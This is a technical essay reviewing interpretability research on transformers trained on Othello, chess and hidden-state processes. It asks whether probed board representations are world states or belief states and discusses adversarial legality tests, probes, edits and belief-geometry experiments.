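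The adversary plays White against the model. At each turn, it tries every legal move and plays the one that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended.

The researchers trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million weights, on different collections of games and with different training targets. Two of these models, both trained by ordinary next-token prediction, are especially useful to compare. One learned from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million human games on Lichess. On ordinary test games, 99.86% of the first model's moves and 99.85% of the second's were legal.

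The table gives the percentage of games in which each opponent succeeded. Games in the first two result columns start from ten-move openings that occurred in the model's training data, and games in the last two start from random openings that did not.

| Opponent | Random-game model | Human-game model | Human-game model, 20 random moves first | Human-game model, 60 random moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
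| Plays random legal moves | 67 | 11 | 24 | 50 |
| Searches for illegal replies | 97 | about 39 | 67 | 86 |

Two models that make legal moves equally often on test games perform very differently against an opponent. The human-game model does well from familiar openings but loses much of its advantage after random ones. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the model concentrating its probability on a few good moves and tending to return to familiar kinds of positions.

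The 97% includes errors other than illegal moves. The random-game model made an illegal move in 44.5% of games, and in another 50.2% it wrongly predicted the end of the game. Predicting the end wrongly is also an error about the rules, since every random game in the training data ended with a result that the rules require, but it's a different error from moving a piece that isn't there.

The adversarial detour used by Vafa, Chen and colleagues plays the model's lowest-ranked legal move. It succeeded against the random-game model only 52% of the time, so the synthetic Othello model's excellent detour scores don't show that the model is sound. An opponent that searched for illegal replies might find many more mistakes.

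Some failures depend on the game's length rather than the board position. The researchers removed games of more than 150 moves from the training data, and many models, especially those trained on all legal moves at once, became unreliable past that length.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether mistakes come from a faulty board. Another of their adversaries chose moves that made a linear board probe as inaccurate as possible. It succeeded against the human-game model in only about 6% of games from familiar openings. Even then, only 19% of the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read, so that board was usually accurate enough to rule out the move the model chose.

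In a further experiment, they trained the network and the probe together, so that the network also learned to represent the board in a form the probe could read. On human games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97% to nearly 100% but did not improve the share of the network's moves that were legal. They conclude that the board representation has little causal role in most of their models.

That conclusion goes too far for the network as a whole, because the probes read only the final layer. After that layer, the network computes only its output scores, so it no longer needs a separate board. The gradients of the board loss and the move loss were nearly at right angles there, but so are most pairs of unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Karvonen, and Davis and colleagues, changed chess networks' moves by editing the board representation at earlier layers. Together, the experiments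 suggest that these networks use their board representation, but that making it more readable at the final layer doesn't correct the computation that turns it into moves.

### Why random games teach the rules better

The synthetic Othello model does far better than the championship model on every test of the rules. One reason is that, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* points out, the best prediction for a random game is a uniform distribution over the legal moves, so a model must identify all of them to predict well. In expert games, a model that confuses a terrible legal move with an illegal one predicts almost as well as one that doesn't.

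The chess models that Balogh and Jelasity trained to match a uniform distribution over the legal moves provide a direct test of this explanation, because they learned from the same games as the ordinary models. If human games teach too little about legality, the uniform target should help with human games and make little difference with random ones. On the largest collections, that is what happened:

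| Training games | Illegal moves, next-token target | Illegal moves, all legal options as target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random | 0.14% | 0.15% |
| 16 million human | 0.15% | 0.02% |

Another reason is that expert players avoid most positions, so a network trained on their games gets no practice at tracking the boards those games never reach. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) reports a similar effect in a language model with 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks in a given order. When the plans covered more of the possible states, the model generally represented the puzzle and its valid actions more accurately.

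Random walks don't always cover many different states. In a block puzzle, a random walk often picks up a block and puts it straight back. Emami and colleagues found that the number of different states in a sample of such walks was typically only 80% of the walk's length, and sometimes as low as 40%. They therefore also generated walks that never returned to an earlier state. An Othello game can't repeat a board, because every move adds a disc.

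The championship model had far fewer games, so the amount of data is still a serious confounder in the Othello comparison. But more data of the same kind doesn't always help, as the taxi models show. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes, and it scored 0.10 on compression and 0.20 on distinction recall. A larger model trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes scored 0.05 and 0.24. The model trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50 and 1.00.

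Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on either 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality human games. The models' top moves were legal about equally often, 96.3% of the time for random games and 96.4% for human games. But the set of moves to which a model gave at least 1% probability matched the full set of legal moves more closely when the model was trained on random games, so random play taught the model more about which other moves the rules allow.

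## Why a determined board cannot separate world states from belief states

Researchers describe the board that probes read from Othello-GPT in terms of world states or beliefs, and both descriptions fit the results equally well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello as a deterministic process that updates a board, and credits the network with a hidden internal model of that board. Nanda and colleagues write that their edits change the model's "belief state of the board".

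A complete transcript determines the board, so an ideal observer always assigns probability 1 to a single position. This fact limits what any experiment on complete transcripts can show, though *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) mentions it only in passing before turning to a game with hidden cards.

### Four things a network might hold

Suppose a network has read a history $h$. Here are four hypotheses about what it then holds:

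| Hypothesis | What the network holds |
|---|---|
| World state | the actual state, as far as the history reveals it |
| Best guess | the single most probable state |
| Full belief | the probability of every state |
| Causal state | only what affects the probabilities of future tokens |

The world-state hypothesis needs some interpretation when the history does not determine the state. Under this hypothesis, a network could then hold at most a list of the states that are still possible, without their probabilities.

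After a complete Othello transcript, that list contains one board, $b(h)$. This board has probability one, so it is also the best guess, and the full belief is the point mass on it:

$$\{i : \eta_i(h) > 0\} = \{b(h)\}, \qquad \arg\max_i \eta_i(h) = b(h), \qquad \eta(h) = e_{b(h)}.$$

Anyone who knows the world state, the best guess or the full belief can therefore work out the other two without the transcript. The causal state differs because it can leave out discs that no longer matter.

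When the transcript determines the board, the usual experiments cannot distinguish among world state, best guess and full belief. A probe learns from examples labelled with boards, and labelling them with beliefs would only rename the labels. An edit that changes the represented board from $b$ to $b'$ also changes the represented belief from $e_b$ to $e_{b'}$, and the model should produce the same legal moves under either description.

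Fine-tuning can't separate world states from belief states in Othello either. Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out that when a probe can predict several versions of the state from a network's activations, the probe doesn't show which version the network uses. Their own test fine-tunes the network and measures how it generalises, but the scores depend only on which histories share a state. World states, best guesses and full beliefs all group Othello histories in the same way.

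### What a best guess costs

The hypotheses make different predictions as soon as the history leaves the current state uncertain. In the three-position walk with an unknown start, the belief after a first L is $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$. The ideal probabilities for L, stay and R are therefore 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A best-guess predictor uses only the most likely position, 2, where all three moves are legal, so it gives each move probability 1/3.

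If the true probabilities are $p$ and a predictor gives $q$, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For the best guess this is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1/3} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.4}{1/3} \approx -0.102 + 0.146 = 0.044 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Over about 23 predictions of this kind, the gap adds up to one nat. The full-belief predictor will then typically have given the observed tokens about 2.7 times as much probability as the best-guess predictor.

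A predictor that only listed the possible positions, and treated them as equally likely, would do much better than the best guess:

| What the predictor holds | After L | Predicted L, stay, R | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full belief | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0 |
| List of possible positions | 1 or 2 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Best guess | 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.044 |

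These gaps are small and exist only while the position is uncertain. A walk usually reveals the position within a few moves, so the average gap over a long walk would be smaller still. Even here, a network could represent slightly less than the full belief and still predict almost as well.

In Othello, all three predictors use the same board, so $p = q$, every logarithm in the sum is $\ln 1 = 0$, and the gap is exactly zero at every move. The training loss therefore doesn't favor any of these representations over the others, and we can't determine which one a network has learned by comparing losses.

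### Squares that depend on each other

Board probes give each square its own probabilities for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". If all 64 readings are certain and correct, they determine the belief about the whole board, because the probability that at least one square differs from its reading is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual squares, which are all zero.

Uncertain readings of individual squares don't determine the belief about the whole board. The observer who missed Black's first move and then saw White play C6 can infer that Black started with C5 or D6. The two possible boards differ only in which of those squares holds a black disc and which is empty. Read separately, C5 and D6 each have a disc with probability 1/2, but those probabilities don't specify that exactly one of them has a disc.

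Now compare a predictor that gives the same probabilities for each square but treats the two squares as independent:

| C5 | D6 | Ideal belief | Belief with independent squares | Black's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | empty | 1/2 | 1/4 | C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| empty | black | 1/2 | 1/4 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |
| black | black | 0 | 1/4 | B6, C7, E3, F4 |
| empty | empty | 0 | 1/4 | C5, D6, E3, F4 |

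In random games, both beliefs also give the same prediction for Black's next move: 1/4 each for E3 and F4, and 1/8 each for B6, C5, C7 and D6. Neither a square-by-square probe nor the predicted move could distinguish them.

The two predictors give different predictions one move later. If Black plays C7, there must be a disc on C5 to trap the white disc on C6. The ideal observer then assigns zero probability to a disc on D6. The predictor with independent squares also becomes certain of the disc on C5, but still assigns probability 1/2 to a disc on D6. White could reply at D7 only if D6 held a black disc, so this predictor gives D7 a probability of 1/14, although the move is illegal on the real board. Its extra loss on White's reply is $\ln(14/13)$, or about 0.074 nats.

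Counting discs would solve the predictor's problem in this example, because only one of the two squares can be occupied. It wouldn't help if the uncertainty were about the colours of two discs.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions joint and separate beliefs need. If a world has parts with $d_1, \dots, d_N$ states, a joint belief over all combinations needs $\prod_n d_n - 1$ dimensions, while separate beliefs about the parts need only $\sum_n (d_n - 1)$. For 64 squares with three possible contents each, a joint belief needs about $3.4\times10^{30}$ dimensions, while separate beliefs need 128.

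Separate beliefs about the parts of a world keep all the information in the joint belief if the joint belief is their product. In the paper's theory, a belief that starts as a product stays one if the parts evolve independently given the token. Othello squares don't meet this condition, because whether a disc flips depends on its neighbours. But the board is certain, so the joint belief is a point mass, which is always a product of point masses on the squares. Separate readings of the squares are therefore complete, however strongly the squares depend on one another.

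A network may not keep the correlations even if it needs them. The same researchers merged five small hidden processes into one stream of tokens, then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are noise ends up with correlated beliefs about the five processes. Tracking the processes jointly takes up to 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. At every noise level, the networks first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. They stayed close to the separate form throughout training with 20% noise, but later expanded with heavier noise.

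A transformer trained on games with an uncertain board might well represent accurate probabilities for each square but lose the correlations between squares. The 99.6% accuracy of the Othello probes is not evidence for or against this.

### Only the corners

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. If an observer is certain of the state, the point is at a corner, while the belief $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$ lies partway along an edge. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called the probability simplex, which has one corner per state. An ideal observer of Othello is always certain of the board state, so its belief is always at a corner.

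Data from the corners alone can't show whether a network represents belief states linearly. One network could store each state's probability and another its square. At a corner every probability is 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither, so both networks store the same numbers and the same linear probe reads both perfectly. For the belief $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$, the second network stores 0.16, 0.36 and 0, and the probe gives the wrong answer.

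Kamel and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction of any future event is linear in the belief. If $v_i$ is the event's probability from state $i$, then

$$P(\text{event}\mid h) = \sum_i \eta_i(h)\,v_i.$$

The ideal predictions for the walk were averages of this kind. A point-mass belief puts all the probability on one board, so the average is the same as the predictions for that board. An Othello network never has to average over boards, so its success can't show that it would average correctly.

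Their appendix also shows that a network could plausibly store a belief in more than one way. In a toy example, an observer must work out which of two coins is in use, and the network adds up the evidence from each toss along one direction of the residual stream. It therefore stores the logarithm of the odds. A belief of 0.6 becomes 0.41 and a belief of 0.9 becomes 2.20, so equal steps in probability are unequal steps in the stream. Probabilities and log odds can't both be linear along the same direction, but telling which one is stored takes several intermediate beliefs.

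Good prediction also doesn't guarantee that a model represents beliefs linearly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves one of their small prediction tasks perfectly without doing so. They therefore treat the linearity they observed in trained networks as an empirical finding, which has to be tested on beliefs that spread probability over more than one state.

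Editing a network's activations doesn't separate world states from belief states on a determined board either. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of interacting random processes, then replaced the represented belief about one process with a belief from another history. When they mixed the two beliefs instead, the predictions fell between those for each belief alone. One could similarly push Othello-GPT's residual stream halfway from "D5 is theirs" to "D5 is mine". But no complete transcript leaves an ideal observer half sure about D5, so training never gave the network a target for that case. An intermediate prediction might mean that the network represents probabilities, or only that its later layers respond smoothly to their input.

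A 512-dimensional stream also has too little room for a simplex with a corner for every Othello board. It can fit at most 513 corners, and Othello has vastly more boards. Shai, Marzen and colleagues conclude that, in general, a transformer for board games would have to compress any belief geometry. In Othello-GPT, the probes find something more like 64 small triangles, one per square, with corners for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The triangular shape isn't evidence that the model represents probabilities, since any three points that aren't in a line form a triangle.

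A small change to the training data would make an ideal observer uncertain about the board. Chawla and colleagues define the board as a function of the moves and the game's rules. After C5, the disc on D5 is black under the ordinary rules, but gone under the variant in which trapped discs disappear. If a network were trained on both games and its input didn't indicate which rules applied, an ideal observer's belief about D5 would be split between "black" and "empty".

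### What a probe's 90% means

In Othello, the ideal observer's probability that a disc is "mine" is always 0 or 1. Probes do produce intermediate probabilities, such as 0.9, but these must come from an error or a limitation in the network or the probe. A probability of 0.9 therefore need not mean that the network is 90% sure.

A probe's output may be uncertain because the probe has too little data. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023) separates a probe's estimated probability from a measure of how much evidence supports it. In one example, the probe estimates with high confidence that olives have a 57% chance of being a fruit, which matches how people judge olives. It has very low confidence about whether olives on a tree belong to the made-up category "blicket". An ordinary probe outputs only one number in both cases. GPP can distinguish the probe's lack of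 evidence from ambiguity in the activations it reads, but neither is the same as an ideal observer's uncertainty.

As with the chess skill probe, good calibration doesn't show whether the network represents a world state or a belief state. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. An ideal observer would be certain and right in all 100, because the moves determine the board. The 0.9 reflects how often the network miscalculates the board or the probe misreads the network.

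Othello-GPT might still represent uncertainty about its own unfinished calculation of the board. It has only eight layers and seems to build the board partly from imperfect heuristics. If its calculation is right about some disc only 90% of the time, it would achieve a lower loss by assigning some probability to the alternatives than by treating the result as certain. To test whether the network represents this uncertainty, we would need the correct probability of each board given only what it has computed so far. The rules of Othello can't supply these probabilities, because they determine a single board for each sequence of moves.

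### What the theorems require

These gaps would matter little if mathematics guaranteed that a good predictor holds a full belief. Kamel and colleagues write that for next-token prediction the network "must carry information at least as strong as" the belief. This is trivially true in one sense, because the transcript itself carries that information.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state broadly enough to include such cases. A vector is a belief state if some function of it can generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities, even if the vector itself contains no probabilities. Since a transformer's final vector almost surely preserves its whole input, even a network with random weights would nearly always satisfy this definition. The interesting claim is that training produces a compact belief that later layers can easily use,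 but good prediction doesn't imply this.

Hu and colleagues prove this with a tiny language that has just two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB:

1. After A or B the next letter is always C, so a perfect predictor can use the same final vector for both.
2. After the C, the predictor needs to know the first letter. A transformer can get it by attending to the first position.
3. The predictor has the lowest possible loss, yet its final vector after the first letter doesn't reveal how the sequence will end.

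The earlier layers at that first position still contain the letter. But in the longer sequences ACCA and BCCB, no layer at the second position needs any information about the first letter, because the next letter is C in either case. At the third position, the model can retrieve the first letter directly from the first position. A trained network would almost surely leave a trace of the letter at the second position, but the loss doesn't require the trace to be large or easy to read.

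A recurrent network couldn't do this, because it can't recover the first letter once its running memory drops it. For this reason, the sufficiency theorems of computational mechanics apply directly to recurrent networks, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious".

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) identify the missing requirement, which is that the transformer's next final vector be predictable from its current one and the next token. They train a second, small network to make that prediction. If both its predictions and the transformer's next-token predictions are perfect, the current vector must be enough to predict the rest of the sequence, because one can predict a token from it, update it with that token, and repeat. Othello-GPT had no such extra objective, so this guarantee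 doesn't cover it.

The literature on decision-making has a similar gap. As Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the classical results show only that an agent *can* act optimally by using beliefs. Nayebi scores agents on bets about future observations and proves that some of this structure is necessary. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two histories, although a bet with at least a 75% chance of success after one has at most a 25% chance after the other. If this happens in a share $q$ of the tested cases, the agent loses on average at least $q/3$ of the success it could have achieved. The theorem assumes that the agent's choices depend on the history only through this memory. For a transformer that can attend to every earlier move, the "memory" may be the whole transcript, which is different for every history.

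Nayebi also shows that optimal even-money bets don't generally reveal the probabilities behind them. In the walk, for example, the full-belief predictor gives another L a probability of 0.2 after the first L, and the best-guess predictor gives it 1/3. Both would bet against it, and they agree on every other even-money bet about the next token. A choice between a bet that wins if the next token is L and a lottery with a 25% chance of winning the same prize would separate them, because the full-belief predictor would take the lottery and the best-guess predictor would bet on L. No lottery can separate them in Othello, because there both predictors give the same probability to every event.

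### The board as a successful prediction

A defender of belief states can reply that the theory passed a test, and that this should count in its favor even though the case was easy. The theory implies that a network trained on Othello should represent a point mass on the correct board, and researchers found a linear representation of the correct board.

Finding a readable board is some evidence against the view that networks only match surface statistics, which gave no reason to expect one. It does not favour full beliefs over world states, because both hypotheses predict it. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. If someone starts with even odds between the two, and a readable board is 90% likely under each, finding one leaves the odds even.

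The order of events also weakens the reply. Li and colleagues found the board in Othello-GPT in 2022, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues proposed their account of transformers in 2024. The theory of optimal prediction is much older, but nobody used it to forecast the results of probing Othello-GPT.

To explain the details, belief theory also needs the assumption that the network keeps a separate belief for each square, because a belief over whole boards wouldn't fit in the stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues predict that separate parts should occupy subspaces at right angles. That doesn't seem to hold for Othello squares. Lee and colleagues' compact probe reads about 99% of squares correctly from at most 104 independent directions, while 64 separate planes, one for each square, would need 128. This suggests that the finding was a less specific success for belief theory than the reply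 implies. It doesn't refute the theory, because the squares aren't independent in the way the theory assumes, and the directions that a probe reads needn't be those in which the network stores the board.

The better argument for belief states is that one theory could cover both certain and uncertain cases, but the evidence for that theory has to come from the uncertain ones.

### What the board does rule out

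The Othello results still rule out several hypotheses. One is that the network holds a vague belief, like that of an observer who knew where each player had moved but not which discs had flipped. If the probe could be right at most half the time on a share $f$ of squares, it would be wrong on at least $f/2$ of the board. The best linear probe is wrong on 0.4%, so $f$ is at most 0.8%, or about half a square per board. If Othello-GPT holds a belief about the board, that belief is therefore nearly certain of the right position.

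The results also rule out the hypothesis that the network represents only the set of legal next moves, because linear probes can recover discs that don't affect that set. The successful edits to unreachable boards also count against the idea that the network only memorised which moves follow which transcripts.

Of the four hypotheses, the causal state is the only one Othello can separate from the others, because boards with different discs sometimes have identical futures. In the earlier example, where only H8 is empty, a probe should do clearly worse on the 42 irrelevant discs than on the 21 in line with H8 if the network kept only the causal state, after allowing for how recently each disc had flipped. The known drop in accuracy near the end of the game could come from discarding irrelevant discs or from ordinary mistakes, and comparing the two groups of discs would help to tell which.

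## Experiments in which the history leaves the state uncertain

We need data that leave an ideal observer unsure of the state to distinguish a full belief from a best guess or a list of possible states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial processes of this kind, Mess3 and RRXOR. In Mess3, the same token can lead from one state to several others, so the process is not unifilar. RRXOR is unifilar, but the observer joins it at an unknown point and so doesn't know the initial state.

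### Mess3

Mess3 has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the letter that belongs to its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. Applying the update rule to a few short sequences gives:

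| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | none |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 2 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 1 |
| A, A, B | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 | 1 |

Every state can produce every token, so the observer never rules a state out. A network that tracked only which states were possible would always hold the same list, and one that tracked only the most likely state would distinguish just three cases. The observer's beliefs, which assign a probability to each of the three states, take a great many values. Plotted in the triangle of possible beliefs, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

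The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens, and it was trained only to predict the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated the ideal belief after every possible sequence, then used linear regression to fit a single map from the final layer's residual stream to those beliefs. The map's output reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

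They ran three controls:

- **Training time:** the fractal appeared gradually during training, and the map's error fell along with the network's loss.
- **Held-out sequences:** a map fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%.
- **Shuffled beliefs:** when they reassigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

The map has only 195 adjustable parameters, and there are 88,572 sequences of up to ten tokens, so memorisation is very unlikely to explain the fractal.

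This rules out a bare best guess and a bare list of possible states, which no experiment on complete Othello transcripts could do. But Mess3 can't separate beliefs from next-token predictions. The probability that the next token is A is

$$P(\text{A}) = 0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1,$$

where $\eta_1$ is the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for B and C with the other two states. The next-token probabilities are therefore a rescaled copy of the belief. A network that stored only those probabilities, in linear form, would produce the same fractal.

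### RRXOR

RRXOR emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. It has five states. An observer who joins at an unknown moment has to work out where each group of three begins, and passes through some of 36 possible beliefs while doing so. Many of these beliefs give the same next-token prediction. For example, an observer who knows that a new group is about to start considers 0 and 1 equally likely, and so does one who knows that the first bit has just been emitted.

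In this experiment, Shai, Marzen and colleagues couldn't read the beliefs well from any single layer, but they could when they joined the residual streams of all the layers into one vector. This makes sense, because the last layer only has to supply the next prediction, and distinctions between beliefs that don't affect that prediction can disappear by then.

They then measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in these measurements ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between the next-token predictions explained 31%. In Mess3, both explained the variation well, as expected.

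The evidence for RRXOR is somewhat weaker than for Mess3. The joined vector has at least 256 numbers, and there are at most 2,046 sequences of up to ten bits, so a regression can fit more of them by chance. The paper describes held-out and shuffled controls only for Mess3. The distances also seem to come from a map fitted to the beliefs, which biases the comparison toward beliefs over next-token predictions.

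Together, the two experiments support the claim that a trained transformer represents graded probabilities over hidden states, which Othello can't support. But the processes had only three and five states, nobody edited the represented beliefs to see whether predictions changed, and finding beliefs doesn't show how the network computes them.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

A transformer has too few layers to update beliefs one token at a time, just as it has too few to update the Othello board that way. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 does instead.

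Attention can add up contributions from earlier tokens, but it can't let one contribution depend on another. The best it can do is start from the belief of someone who has seen nothing and add a separate correction for each token:

$$r_t = P(S_t) + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\big[P(S_t \mid z_s) - P(S_t)\big],$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $z_s$ is the token at step $s$. In Mess3 each correction shrinks by the same factor with every further step, $\zeta = 1-3x$, where $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The trained network's attention weights shrank by almost exactly this factor, and hardly depended on which tokens it had seen.

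To see how good the approximation is, take one of their settings, in which $x = 0.15$ and a state emits its own letter 60% of the time:

| Tokens so far | State 1, sum of corrections | State 1, exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ten As | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The sum is inaccurate on long runs of A because it counts every A in full, although each A makes the next one less surprising. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections rather than the exact beliefs. The MLP then transformed this fractal into a close copy of the exact one. The activations after attention matched the formula well when states emitted their own letter 20% to 60% of the time, and less well outside that range.

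Their theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when $x$ is greater than 1/3. In that range $\zeta$ is negative, so a token should count for a state at one step and against it at the next. A single head shouldn't be able to do this, because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predict worse, and adding a second head fixed both problems. I doubt anyone who thought the fractal was an artefact of regression would have predicted this.

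### Beliefs about several parts at once

The five-process experiment of Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues used three Mess3 processes and two of another kind. Each combination of their outputs became one of 432 tokens, so a token doesn't show that five processes produced it. When the processes were independent, 11 dimensions covered 95% of the variation in the network's activations. That is close to the 10 dimensions for separate beliefs and far fewer than the 135 that a joint belief would need to cover the same share. But each process's belief again corresponds one-to-one with the prediction for its own part of the next token, so this experiment, like the Mess3 one, can't distinguish a representation of the belief from a representation of the prediction.

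Ehrlich and colleagues found evidence that models trained on their pairs of interacting processes use their beliefs to make predictions. Linear maps recovered the belief about each process almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). Swapping in a belief from another history closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief. Such edits did not work well for some other processes they tried.

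The researchers also tested what happens when an observer sees less. In one experiment, the ideal beliefs needed 8 dimensions when both processes were visible. They needed about 22 after one process's tokens were removed from the data, because an observer who sees only one process has correlated beliefs about the two. In the networks, the number of dimensions that covered 95% of the variation also rose, from 16 to 27 on average, with an increase in all ten comparisons. Hiding moves in a board game should have a similar effect.

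### Larger language models

Results on scale conflict so far. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 different hidden Markov models, without further training. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the ideal beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

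For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities could. When Balcells and colleagues edited in a different belief over the last ten positions, predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, while random beliefs had no such effect. However, the next-token prediction is one component of a belief, and the edits may have worked through that component alone. Probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it, so part of the high $R^2$ does not come from tracking a hidden state.

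Dai, Gao and colleagues are more sceptical in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). In OLMo-2-1B, a linear probe read the ideal belief well, but editing that belief didn't change the model's predictions to match, even when the edit replaced the whole residual vector at a position. The same was true in the earliest layers of a Qwen model, though edits to its later layers succeeded. The most effective edits overall used a predictor that uses only a window of recent tokens. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the ideal prediction from such windows and don't carry out exact step-by-step inference.

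This comparison is not quite even, because the edits to the window predictor changed its next-token scores, which are closer to the output than a belief is. The two accounts are also hard to separate on these processes, because the last few tokens nearly determine the belief when old evidence fades quickly. In Othello, by contrast, the colour of a disc can depend on a move from much earlier in the game.

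*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses more realistic data. A hidden variable with eight states steers a teacher model's writing, and a student model trains on the resulting text. A linear map from the student's residual stream recovers a noisy version of the ideal belief about the variable. But a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, without learning how one state constrains the next, came within about 0.08 of the student's $R^2$. After enough text in one state, the state is obvious and the ideal belief is close to a point mass. Only the small difference between the two models is evidence that the student learned the hidden process.

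### A poker model

Card games have hidden information by design. Kamel and colleagues studied six-player Texas hold'em, in which players combine private cards with shared ones. They generated more than two million hands with simple programs that bet according to simulated winning chances and randomly chosen playing styles. They trained a GPT-2 network on the written records to predict tokens that they had cut out and moved to the end, rather than every next token. The network could therefore use what happened after a gap to fill it.

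They first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. The record includes the cards that determine the rank, so an ideal observer is certain of it. This part therefore repeats the Othello experiment in another game.

The second was equity, a hand's chance of winning, with every private card hidden except player one's. A nonlinear probe's predictions correlated with simulated equity at 0.59, so they accounted for about 35% of its variation.

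This is weak evidence for a belief state. Equity is a single number, and many different beliefs about the opponents' cards imply the same equity. It also depends heavily on player one's own cards, which are in the network's input, so a probe could do fairly well without any inference from the betting. The paper doesn't calculate the exact distribution over hidden cards, and it reports no edits and no probes of an untrained network. Equity was easiest to read in the first few layers, where the network has done the least computation from which to infer anything.

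The nonlinear probe fits poorly with the paper's own theory. The ideal prediction of any future event is linear in the belief, so if a network stored its belief linearly, a linear probe should be able to read the chance of winning. Kamel and colleagues also point to triangular shapes in plots of the activations, whose corners may correspond to beliefs held with certainty, but they leave this interpretation for future work.

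### Two sets of rules in one network

Chawla and colleagues created uncertainty in Othello itself by training some of their networks on an equal mixture of unlabeled transcripts from ordinary Othello and a variant. One variant flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the same moves produce the same board in both games until a move traps at least three discs in a row. After that the boards differ, though the moves may stay legal under both sets of rules for a long time.

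In random games, the ideal probability of each rule set $g$ after moves $s$ is easy to calculate:

$$P(g \mid s) \propto P(g)\prod_{k}\frac{1}{|V_k(g)|},$$

where $V_k(g)$ is the set of moves that were legal under $g$ at step $k$, and any illegal move makes the product zero. Suppose a player has 8 legal moves under the ordinary rules and 10 under the variant, and chooses one that both allow. The odds of ordinary Othello then rise by a factor of 10/8, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.56.

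Chawla and colleagues measured this graded doubt by training linear probes to predict the exact probability. From the fifth layer on, the probes' predictions were typically within about 0.1 of it. In the first four layers, they were no better than those of a probe that received only the list of moves. The researchers also edited a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers on transcripts that fit both games. Before the edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game. Edits in opposite directions changed this share to 68% and 1%.

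Chawla and colleagues measured uncertainty about the rules, which should extend to any disc on which the two games disagree. They probed for each game's version of the board separately, but they didn't test whether a version is represented more strongly when it is more probable. The 48% doesn't settle this either, because it is an average. It could come from a network that hedged in every position, or from one that picked one game in each position and chose ordinary Othello about half the time.

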